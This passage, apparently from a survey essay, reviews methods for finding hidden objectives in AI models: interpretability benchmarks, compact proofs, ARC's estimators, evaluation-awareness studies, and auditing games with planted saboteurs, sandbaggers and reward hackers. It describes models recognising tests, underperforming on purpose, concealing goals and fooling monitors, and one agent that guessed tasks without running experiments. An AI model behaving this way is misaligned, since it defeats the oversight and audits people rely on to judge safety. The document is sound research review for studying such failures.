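| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 83% | 1 |

Gemini did best on the planted circuits and worst by far on the natural one. Khan and colleagues attribute this to some components of the natural circuit that look important through the logit lens but have little causal effect, which Gemini often took to be important. A single circuit with ten components can't establish a ranking, and Khan and colleagues had to work out its reference answers themselves. But the result does show that a model can score well on planted circuits and still have a weakness that matters on natural ones.

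They also found that an agent may skip the experiments even when a task has a planted answer. When they gave 31 of the planted tasks to Claude Code, it intervened on the network in only 15. In 12 it relied on observation, and in four it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network. It still identified the overall task 77% of the time, as often as Khan's own agent.

*Pando*, by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, aims to remove this kind of shortcut. It tests whether tools that look inside a model reveal anything that an investigator couldn't learn by questioning the model. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each decision depends on one to four of ten facts in the input. In one scenario, a model answers yes to violating a policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

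They trained a third of the models to explain their rule truthfully and a third to give no explanation. The remaining third make decisions by the true rule but confidently cite a false one that uses entirely different facts. These models mislead people, but they are not strategic, since they recite a false rule only because Zhong and colleagues trained them to. (Other researchers have planted objectives that a model actively conceals.)

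An investigator sees ten of a model's decisions, and sometimes the output of one interpretability tool. It writes down a rule, and a second model uses that rule to predict the other 90 decisions. Zhong and colleagues show that the most a tool can add to the accuracy of these predictions is

√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where Y is the model's decision on a new input X, W is the tool's output, D is the set of decisions already seen and V is the model's own explanation. I is the mutual information, meaning how much the tool reveals about the decision that the other three do not. If a truthful explanation already gives the rule away, this is zero and even a perfect tool adds nothing.

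The results fit this. Here is how often the predictions were right:

| What the investigator sees | Truthful explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's stated reasons | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

Relevance patching estimates how strongly each fact in the input pushes the model towards yes or no. It was the best of the tools for looking inside the model, and it remained useful when the model's stated reasons were false. A simpler method of the same type also helped. The logit lens, circuit tracing, and a method that breaks activations into candidate features gave no reliable improvement. Zhong and colleagues found that the logit lens's output reflected which fact it was applied to much more than whether the model's decision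 depended on that fact.

Zhong and colleagues also asked Claude Code to improve on these methods. It had a numerical score to optimize, which is the kind of clear target that agents handle well. It ran 78 experiments in about 25 hours, but improved accuracy over relevance patching by only one or two percentage points, within the margin of error, and found no new source of information.

### What planted rules show about natural networks

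Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their models are unrealistic, but argue that failure on them is informative, because a tool that can't find a short rule people put there on purpose is unlikely to find a more complicated one that arose by itself. This is reasonable, but not safe to assume for every tool. Researchers built the candidate features for the original Gemma model before anyone trained the hidden rules into it, so there may have been no features that matched those rules. A rule that a model learned in its original training might be easier to find.

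Success on planted rules is weaker evidence because the investigator can benefit from knowing what sort of answer to expect. Zhong and colleagues included a simple program that doesn't use the model's internals. It assumes the rule is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no checks, finds trees that fit the ten known decisions, and takes a vote among them. When the models gave false explanations, the program was right 78.5% of the time, almost the same as relevance patching. Knowing the form of the rule therefore helped about as much as the best method of examining the model's internals, but nobody knows the form of the rules in a natural network.

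The tools also work well only on simple rules. Relevance patching, the best of them, was 97% accurate on rules that depend on one fact and 61% accurate on rules that depend on four. Always giving the more common answer could be right up to about 60% of the time, so relevance patching was little better than this baseline on the harder rules. Deciding whether a model intends to deceive its users probably depends on more than four facts.

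One part of Zhong's method does carry over to natural networks. People can score an explanation by how well it predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs, even if they don't agree on which explanation is right. A wrong description of the name movers, such as the one about months, would fail this test quickly. But two incompatible explanations can differ in their predictions only on inputs that nobody has tried. Some researchers have therefore tried to turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee that covers every possible input.

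## Proving bounds on a network from an explanation of it

When researchers disagree about which explanation of a network is right, they can compare how much each one lets them prove about the network. They need a precise statement to prove, and the easiest is a lower bound on accuracy, such as "this network answers correctly on at least 95% of these inputs". *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) turned explanations of very small networks into proofs of such bounds, which can be used to score an explanation regardless of who wrote it.

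### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained their 151 main networks, from different random starting points, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models, with only one attention head and about 8,300 weights each. On average, they were right on 99.92% of inputs.

The most direct way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input and count the right answers. With 64 choices for each of four positions, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. A computer can run them all, and the record of the run proves the exact accuracy. This requires no understanding of the network, but it soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. With 20 positions there are about 10³⁶ inputs, and running them all would take roughly 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-3,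 its 2020 language model.

To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues worked out what the networks do. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as it would give a number one smaller, then copies the numbers it attends to into the output. Given 10, 12, 11 and 3, the head puts about 73% of its weight on 12, 21% on 11 and 6% on 10, so the network answers 12. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

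### How the explanation shortens the proof

The network scores every possible answer and outputs the one with the highest score. In effect, each number in the input raises or lowers a wrong answer's score by its own separate amount. To rule out the wrong answer 8 for the input 5, 9, 2, 7, we can check two other inputs, one with the 2 replaced by a second 5 and one with the 5 replaced by a second 2. If 8 scores below the correct answer on both, it must also do so on the original input, because the numbers' combined effect there is the average of their combined effects on the other two.

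The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the network makes its prediction) and one other. There are 87,360 such combinations, and each needs a few checks. For each combination the proof assumes the worst order, and it counts an input as wrong if any of its simplified versions fails. This caution lowers the guaranteed accuracy to 95.3% on average, but the proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than running every input.

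Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem, which people prove once, that a certain calculation on the weights of any network of this type never gives a number higher than the network's true accuracy. The second is the record of that calculation for one network. A false explanation therefore can't produce a false guarantee. If someone based the calculation on the mistaken idea that these networks output the last number, the bound would be valid but nearly worthless. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this as a general test, in which a verifier program takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound.

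Such a test would avoid some of the disputes that Haklay and colleagues ran into, such as whether head 2.6 in Pythia-160M behaves regularly enough to be called a previous-token head. A proof that relied on this label would have to assume the worst case wherever the head didn't behave as labeled, and the bound would show how much those exceptions mattered. But nobody seems to have built such a proof for a circuit of that size.

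### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on the 151 networks. These four show the trade-off:

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check parts of the network separately, allowing for links between them | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
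| Check parts separately, ignoring the links | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The last two rows show how much a piece of understanding can improve a bound. Suppose two parts of a network both add to the right answer's lead. When the largest number is 40, the first part adds 0 and the second adds between 9 and 11. When it is 50, the first adds 10 and the second adds between −1 and 1. The lead is at least 9 in both cases. But a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets a lower bound of 0 + (−1) = −1, which is too low to show that the right answer wins.

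A researcher who knows that the second part depends almost entirely on the largest number can move the second part's average into the first part. The first part then adds 10 in both cases and at most 1 is left over, so the researcher can recover the lead of 9 in the proof. In the real networks, this trick raised the guarantee from 35% to 70% with about the same amount of arithmetic.

Across strategies, using more understanding of the network gave shorter proofs but weaker guarantees, because every simplification discards some information. Among proofs of the same type and length, however, a more accurate explanation gave a tighter bound. Some strategies assumed that the head's attention follows a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, and networks closer to this pattern tended to have higher guarantees.

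The strategies also worked on longer inputs. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, the method in the second row guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes.

Estimating a network's accuracy doesn't require a proof. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would estimate the accuracy of the four-number networks to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The proof is useful because it covers every input and tests the explanation.

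### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle was the part of each network that nobody could explain. A proof has to allow for unexplained errors combining in the worst possible way. If a hundred errors of 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. When Gross and colleagues approximated three of a network's weight matrices separately, the actual error was small, but the worst-case bound on it was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee useless.

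Better interpretability might not solve this. Gross and colleagues suspect that such errors often cancel out for no short, understandable reason, in which case even a perfect investigator could not find one.

The problem gets worse in deeper networks, because each layer can magnify the errors of the one before. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives the bound as

εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + new error,

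where εₗ is the error after layer l and Kₗ is the most by which that layer can magnify a difference. If every layer can double the error and adds 0.1 of its own, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and over 100 after ten.

That paper also describes how, after the first proofs, researchers applied the method to networks trained on group operations, such as combining rotations. They again found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length, but people had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. The paper proposes to automate this with a *crosscoder*, a second network trained to represent the first one's activations, at many layers at once, as combinations of a few candidate features. A general recipe could then turn any crosscoder into a proof.

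So far this works only in principle. The main experiments used a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. One source of error is that several features act on the same neuron at once, so the researchers trained crosscoders to let one feature dominate. This raised the strongest feature's average share from 30% to 80%, but made the description of the activations about 20% less accurate. They obtained meaningful bounds for single layers but not for the whole model.

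*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to the same goal. It requires an explanation's parts, when put back together, to match the model's observed behaviour, and it measures how faithful and how complex the explanation is. This also makes the target more precise, but somebody still has to choose which behaviour to match.

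### Estimating behaviour without a full proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the project on compact proofs, is trying to do without worst-case assumptions. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes ARC's aim as combining interpretability with formal verification. ARC's *heuristic explanations* are mathematical descriptions of a network's structure. An algorithm uses them to estimate the network's behaviour, without guaranteeing that the estimate is right. The explanations may be as large as the network and just as hard for people to read.

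ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a detector that flags a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each of which holds in one case in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by running the model would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but measuring each condition separately takes about three million samples in total.

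A proof can't simply assume that the three conditions are independent. Without further information, it can establish only that the probability of all three occurring together is at most one in a million, because they might always do so. If they do, the heuristic estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. ARC answers that there would then be a reason they occur together, and a good explanation would include it.

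ARC's standard for success is the *matching sampling principle*. Write M(c, x) for the output of a network with weights θ, where the input consists of a context c and a remainder x. ARC conjectures that for every type of network there is an estimator G, and for every set of weights an explanation π not much longer than the weights themselves, such that

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].

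E means the average and Var the variance, each over the variable in the subscript. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples, which is 10,000 samples if ε is 0.01. The estimator has to be at least this accurate in roughly the time the sampling would take. The context prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it works from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If the explanation suggests an average output of 0 but a hundred tested inputs all give 1, a pollster would estimate 1, while a mechanistic estimator would stay very close to 0 until the explanation accounted for the pattern. This is a sensible precaution against a strategic model. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so its attempt to formalise interpretability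 still relies on people to judge which estimators qualify.

### Results on untrained networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), ARC's researchers meet this standard for one type of network, randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention heads. Their method estimates a network's average output on random inputs without running the network.

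The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A neuron that outputs its input when the input is positive, and 0 otherwise, then has an average output of exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Each neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so in a wide network its input also roughly follows a bell curve, and the calculation can continue layer by layer. The method also tracks how the neurons' values vary together and how far their distributions depart from a bell curve.

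On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would take. A sample of that size would usually contain no such event. The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper, and with eight hidden layers the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The current software is also often slower than sampling, despite doing less arithmetic.

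A network with random weights has not learned anything, so there is little to explain. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the explanation each time training changes the weights, and ARC expects this to be much harder. In a trained network, specific departures from the bell curve can matter a lot, and the explanation would have to specify which ones the estimator should track.

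### What a bound can and cannot say about a strategic model

Suppose somebody proved that a chatbot gives a harmless answer to at least 99.9% of the prompts in a stated set. The proof would give protection that rerunning an experiment does not. It would hold even if the model could recognise tests, because it covers the answers that the model's fixed weights produce for every prompt in the set, including any the model recognises as tests. It would also hold if a dishonest agent had written the explanation, provided that somebody else had chosen the statement to be proved.

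Failures on the remaining 0.1% of inputs could still matter. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the network could give any output, and a model built to fail on a particular signal could do so on just one of them. A proof about average accuracy is therefore poorly suited to ruling out rare, deliberate failures unless its bound is extremely close to 100%.

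A bound also depends on the choice of prompts. Gross and colleagues counted every sequence of numbers equally, but nobody can list everything people will ask a chatbot. A researcher at ARC argued in June 2026 that it is reasonable to learn about such inputs from samples, because the world has not been trained to fool anyone, though the model may have been. Sampling would help with the questions people ask now, but not with a model that behaves differently only in situations absent from the samples.

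A bound on a model's score would not be enough to determine what the model can do. A model could provably score below 10% on a test of dangerous knowledge because it lacks the knowledge or because it is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

To deal with hidden aims, ARC would add a catastrophe detector, a program C that marks each output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The estimator would then calculate how often C(M(x)) equals 1, and developers would train the model to reduce that number. This gives researchers a formal target, but C still has to make the hard judgement of which outputs are catastrophic. ARC suggests building C from language models that investigate each output, and acknowledges that a smarter model could learn to fool it. The estimate could then be perfectly accurate about how often C outputs 1 but leave out the catastrophes that C fails to detect.

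ARC also hopes to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, which is closer to what people mean by a hidden aim. The researcher at ARC says nobody has yet turned this into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who likes formal verification, complains in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that many papers claim too much for it. It would be easy to make the same mistake here by treating a bound on a model's behaviour as a finding about its aims.

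Heuristic explanations also protect less against a dishonest investigator than proofs do. ARC wants a separate program to write the explanation as it monitors the model's training, so that people can rely on how the explanation was produced, and does not require its estimator to check that the explanation is true. One reason to monitor training is that cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can learn how it works from the finished code. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, studying them afterwards might be hopeless. But if an AI agent wrote the explanation, people would have to trust that agent, which a compact proof would not require.

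These methods have all been tested on networks far smaller than frontier models. A model with a trillion weights is about 120 million times as large as the networks in Gross's main experiments, three million times as large as the untrained networks with four hidden layers, and 30,000 times as large as the story-writing model, for which the crosscoder gave no useful overall bound. In *Returning to ARC*, published in August 2026, ARC's executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks good explanations of such models very likely exist, but gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is practical.

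## Finding objectives that a model was trained to conceal

Nobody can yet prove much about a whole frontier model, so investigators have to look for hidden objectives by testing its behaviour and examining its internals. Both become harder if the model strategically changes its behaviour when it detects a test. Since 2025, researchers have measured how well such investigations work by training models to conceal an objective and asking people or AI agents to find it.

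### When more tests stop helping

Suppose a model has a fault that shows up in one test out of ten. The probability that fifty independent tests all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. After fifty clean tests, a developer could be fairly confident that the model doesn't have the fault.

Now suppose the model recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those. The fault can show only in the other 5%, so each test reveals it with probability 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The probability that fifty tests all miss it rises to 0.995⁵⁰, or about 0.78, and the developer would need about 1,050 tests to get back to 0.005. In general, if the fault shows with probability p in a test that the model doesn't recognise, and the model recognises a share r of tests, then n tests all miss the fault with probability

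(1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ.

For yeast, r is 0, so biologists can rely on repetition. If r is 1, the expression equals 1, so more tests add nothing.

This arithmetic assumes that somebody notices the fault whenever it shows, that the tests are independent, and that the model never shows the fault in a test it recognises. Independence is the easiest assumption to get wrong. If one person wrote all fifty tests in the same style, the model might recognise either all of them or none. If there is a 95% chance that it recognises them all, the tests have a just over 95% chance of missing the fault, and adding more tests in that style barely helps. The third assumption may be too pessimistic, since a model can recognise a test and still show the fault.

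### How often models notice a test

OpenAI acknowledged in late 2026 that each new generation of its models detects tests more easily. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that the company relies on. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test of whether models respect warnings and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 5% to 24% of the real ones.

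The models behaved worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points, the opposite of what people usually fear. Hsu and Arnesen think this is because of how the models interpreted the test's purpose. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material. The test cases and real cases matched only roughly, and the study covered only six models. But if this explanation is right, a test that models recognise may make them look either safer or more dangerous than they are.

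The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's published account of that model's testing, describes an investigator that uses interpretability tools to review transcripts of an automated audit. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that treating it as a test affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

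If awareness had suppressed the fault in all of those 43%, fifty tests would miss it with probability 0.05, ten times the original figure. That is a worst case, because awareness can change a model's choice without making it better behaved. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction. The 43% could also be too low. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report, summarised in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe.

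In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), an outsider, tried to measure the effect directly by giving models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. We would expect them from a strategic model, but also from a model that takes the extra line as a hint not to cheat.

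*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the problem isn't confined to American companies.

Developers are trying to make their tests more realistic. Anthropic now builds some from real internal transcripts. OpenAI found that a simulation based on a real conversation can still seem artificial to a model, because the model may notice inconsistent responses from simulated tools. A test that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so developers can't measure r once and assume it will stay the same.

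### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour, and another group tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran an influential early game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how its answers are scored) and to keep this objective secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams who investigated the model found the objective.

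Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate, and more data is hard to collect because people who have learned the answer can't play again. AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like, so in July 2025 Anthropic had an agent play the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent, which could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, found the objective in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

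Interpretability tools and searching the training data mattered most for winning the game. In one run, the agent used an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by checking the model's behavior. The tool only had to help the agent find hypotheses worth testing, so it could be useful even if many of them were wrong. However, the success rates may be too high, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, and an outside auditor might not have the training data.

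Anthropic also tested two agents with narrower jobs. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher specified, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

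Sheshadri and colleagues wanted to know whether results like these depended on the particular model. They trained 56 versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally. They also trained the models not to confess. In March 2026, they reported that models given the stronger form of this training confessed in only about 1% to 2% of attempts.

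An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. These are some of the results:

| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent can only chat with the model | 35.5% |
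| Automated text completion | The model continues many pieces of plain text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | The model writes what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | The model has to continue from an opening written for its answer | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | The agent reads summaries of another automated auditor's conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool changes the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

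The three best tools were *black-box* tools, which use only a model's input and output text. For each, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques worked no better than chatting. *White-box* tools, which read or change the model's internals, helped on some models but never as much as the best black-box tools.

User sampling, which has a model write the user's side of a conversation, can reveal a behaviour that the model doesn't admit to. When the tool was used on the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent noticed this, compared how the model treated users from different companies, and found the favouritism in at least 14 of 16 runs. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour.

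White-box tools did better on a model that was sceptical about laws regulating AI. With chat alone, the agent identified this scepticism in one of 16 runs. A tool that breaks activations into candidate features raised the number of successful runs to eight, by surfacing features for AI governance and regulation. An activation oracle, which is a second model trained to describe activations in words, raised it to 14. But two of the automated black-box tools raised it to 15.

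The tools helped least on the models that were hardest to investigate. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded on an average of 51.3% of runs with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest. On the hardest type, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than about two percentage points. On average, white-box tools slightly lowered the success rate for every type of model given the stronger training against confession.

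The agent also used its tools badly. When it could use text completion without a helper model, it didn't try it in two-thirds of runs. In another case, the model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. The candidate features pointed to the input and output formats of such problems, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A better agent might get more out of the same tools, so these results don't show how useful white-box tools could become.

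### How often investigators accuse harmless models

All 56 of Sheshadri's models had a hidden aim, and the agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. The success rates therefore don't show how often the agent would flag a harmless model, which matters a lot if hidden aims are rare. Suppose ten models out of 1,000 have one, and a method catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the harmless models. It will flag nine models with hidden aims and 99 without, so only one flag in twelve will be correct.

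Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included harmless decoys in a game they ran at the UK's AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers check their real ability. The other three did as well as they could but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to say which models were sandbagging.

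In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts, and using probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three harmless models. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, and they got two right, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

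Transcripts misled the blue team because the harmless models' odd habits looked suspicious. The probes were more useful and correctly pointed to one of the sandbaggers. But they also responded to some of the odd habits, and the team struggled to tell when to trust them.

Retraining worked best. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a question from the test restored its full performance, but training on examples from a different kind of test did not work. The single example also sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend the technique for removing sandbagging rather than detecting it. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know what a model can do, but it doesn't establish whether the model has been hiding something.

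An audit at Anthropic went much better, but its task was easier. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at the company, but didn't train them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and one researcher had two hours to examine the results. He identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of attempted sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

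The agent's own report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores. In one, the model stated in its private reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, then considered whether it was being tested and whether refusing an unauthorised request would lead to more freedom later.

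Catching three saboteurs out of three is encouraging but weak evidence, because an auditor who caught only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three in a row about 5% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues also point out that a saboteur that noticed the audit could behave well until it ended.

### Whether a model's internals can mislead

These results suggest that investigators can't rely on a model's answers or behavior. Some researchers hope that its internals will be more trustworthy. Investigators can read the weights regardless of the model's answers, and a network can't rewrite its weights during an experiment to obstruct them. A deceptive model may give perfect answers, but some computation inside it must still produce the deception.

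Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on mechanistic interpretability, once held a version of this view. In 2025 he argued against it in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He still finds the reasoning appealing, but thinks it holds behavioural methods to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either.

A model's weights are fixed, but most tools read activations, which also depend on the input. If a model recognises a test and behaves well as a result, the activations recorded during the test may show no sign of what it would do elsewhere. Researchers can respond by looking for that recognition and suppressing it. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where steering the activations worked better than more complicated methods.

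Training could also have shaped the weights before the researcher sees them. If developers keep changing a model until a particular tool no longer detects anything wrong, they may remove the bad objective or leave it in a form that the tool can't detect. This can happen without the model planning it, just as DeepSeek's prover could exploit a fault in Lean without understanding it. Taylor and colleagues found a mild version of the problem. The odd habits that the red team trained into its models set off the probes and seemed to make new probes harder to train.

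Nanda's case, however, doesn't depend on models hiding anything. Concepts can be spread across many neurons, the tools make errors, and researchers have no ground truth to check their explanations against. He considers it especially hard to prove that a model contains no deception, because researchers would have to know they hadn't missed any. He asks how much of the model they would need to understand, and whether even 99.99% would be enough.

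One reply to Nanda proposes that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around this by running only the part they understood, which would leave out any deception in the rest. Other commenters doubt that this is close to practical. One estimates that existing explanations account for at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that they describe. Another objects that a reconstruction can carry information that its labels don't cover, so researchers might wrongly think they had understood a part.

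Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth having as one safeguard among several, because its errors may differ from those of behavioural tests. Suppose the tests miss a deceptive model 20% of the time and an interpretability tool misses it 50% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it only 10% of the time, so even a poor tool halves the miss rate. If the tool fails on every model that gets past the tests, the miss rate stays at 20%. Using both also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, again independently, 19% of harmless models get at least one flag.

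Another commenter makes the best argument for expecting more from interpretability than Sheshadri's results suggest. Companies train commercial models heavily to sound friendly and harmless, while the models in research papers have had much less of this training. Questions and clever prompts may therefore work better on research models than on commercial ones, and a commercial model's internals may be more reliable than its answers. This is plausible, but the white-box tools in AuditBench did worst on the models trained more strongly against confessing, which is some evidence against it.

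### Aims that nobody planted

Planting an objective lets researchers score an investigation, but it is hard to tell whether an objective that arose by itself would be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model for one narrow purpose changes a small part of it in ways that tools can often read, which would make planted behaviours easier to find than objectives that developed gradually. Taylor and colleagues point out that planting can also make detection harder, because their sandbagging models learned to underperform without reasoning about it, while a model that chose to sandbag might write down its plan. The success rates in these games therefore do not set a lower or upper limit on how often investigators would find an objective that arose by itself.

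None of the games fully tested a strategic model either. Most of the models had learned a fixed habit, such as denying a behaviour when asked about it or failing a test unless a password appears. As far as anyone knows, they didn't hide things to protect an aim of their own or change tactics when an investigator tried something new. A method that found every planted objective could still fail on a model that did.

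This matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and our method finds 58% of planted behaviours and never flags a harmless model. If natural aims are as easy to find as planted ones, a clean audit lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If a model with a hidden aim would recognise the audit and behave well throughout, the chance stays at 10%. We can measure the 58% in the games, but we can't use them to determine which of these situations we are in.

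When an audit does find something, people can check that specific claim even if they did not plant the behaviour themselves. Anthropic's agents found several unplanned behaviours in Claude 4, including a "spiritual bliss" state that it tended to drift into, and the company could confirm these by reading the conversations. But the model had no obvious reason to hide them, so they were probably much easier to find than an objective it was concealing.

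## AI agents as the investigators

An AI agent can reach a wrong conclusion about a network and argue for it convincingly without intending to mislead. Bowkis and colleagues think such mistakes could lead a company to release a dangerous model. Their argument covers alignment research as a whole, but they expect companies to use measurements of a model's internals as part of the evidence.

### How honest research could clear a dangerous model

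Bowkis and colleagues imagine a company that uses each generation of its AI agents to help study the next. Agent 1 and the company's researchers run experiments on Agent 2 and combine the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 2 is not *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is high enough, the company deploys Agent 2, which then helps to assess Agent 3.

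The argument sets sabotage aside and assumes that the agents doing the research are not scheming. It has four main premises:

1. Nobody can measure safety directly, because that would mean giving a possibly dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and watching what it did. Researchers measure proxies instead, such as scores on honesty tests, and then judge how much these reveal about the model.
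2. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. The mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice.
3. Agents make some mistakes that people would not make, so reviewers may not think to look for them.
4. In most sciences, later work exposes the mistakes that reviewers missed. Here the company might deploy a misaligned model before anybody found the mistake in its assessment.

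If all four premises hold, a company could check its agents' research carefully and still be confident in a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen but do not estimate how likely it is. Recent experiments with AI agents that do research provide some evidence on each premise, although most were designed for other purposes.

### Optimising a proxy

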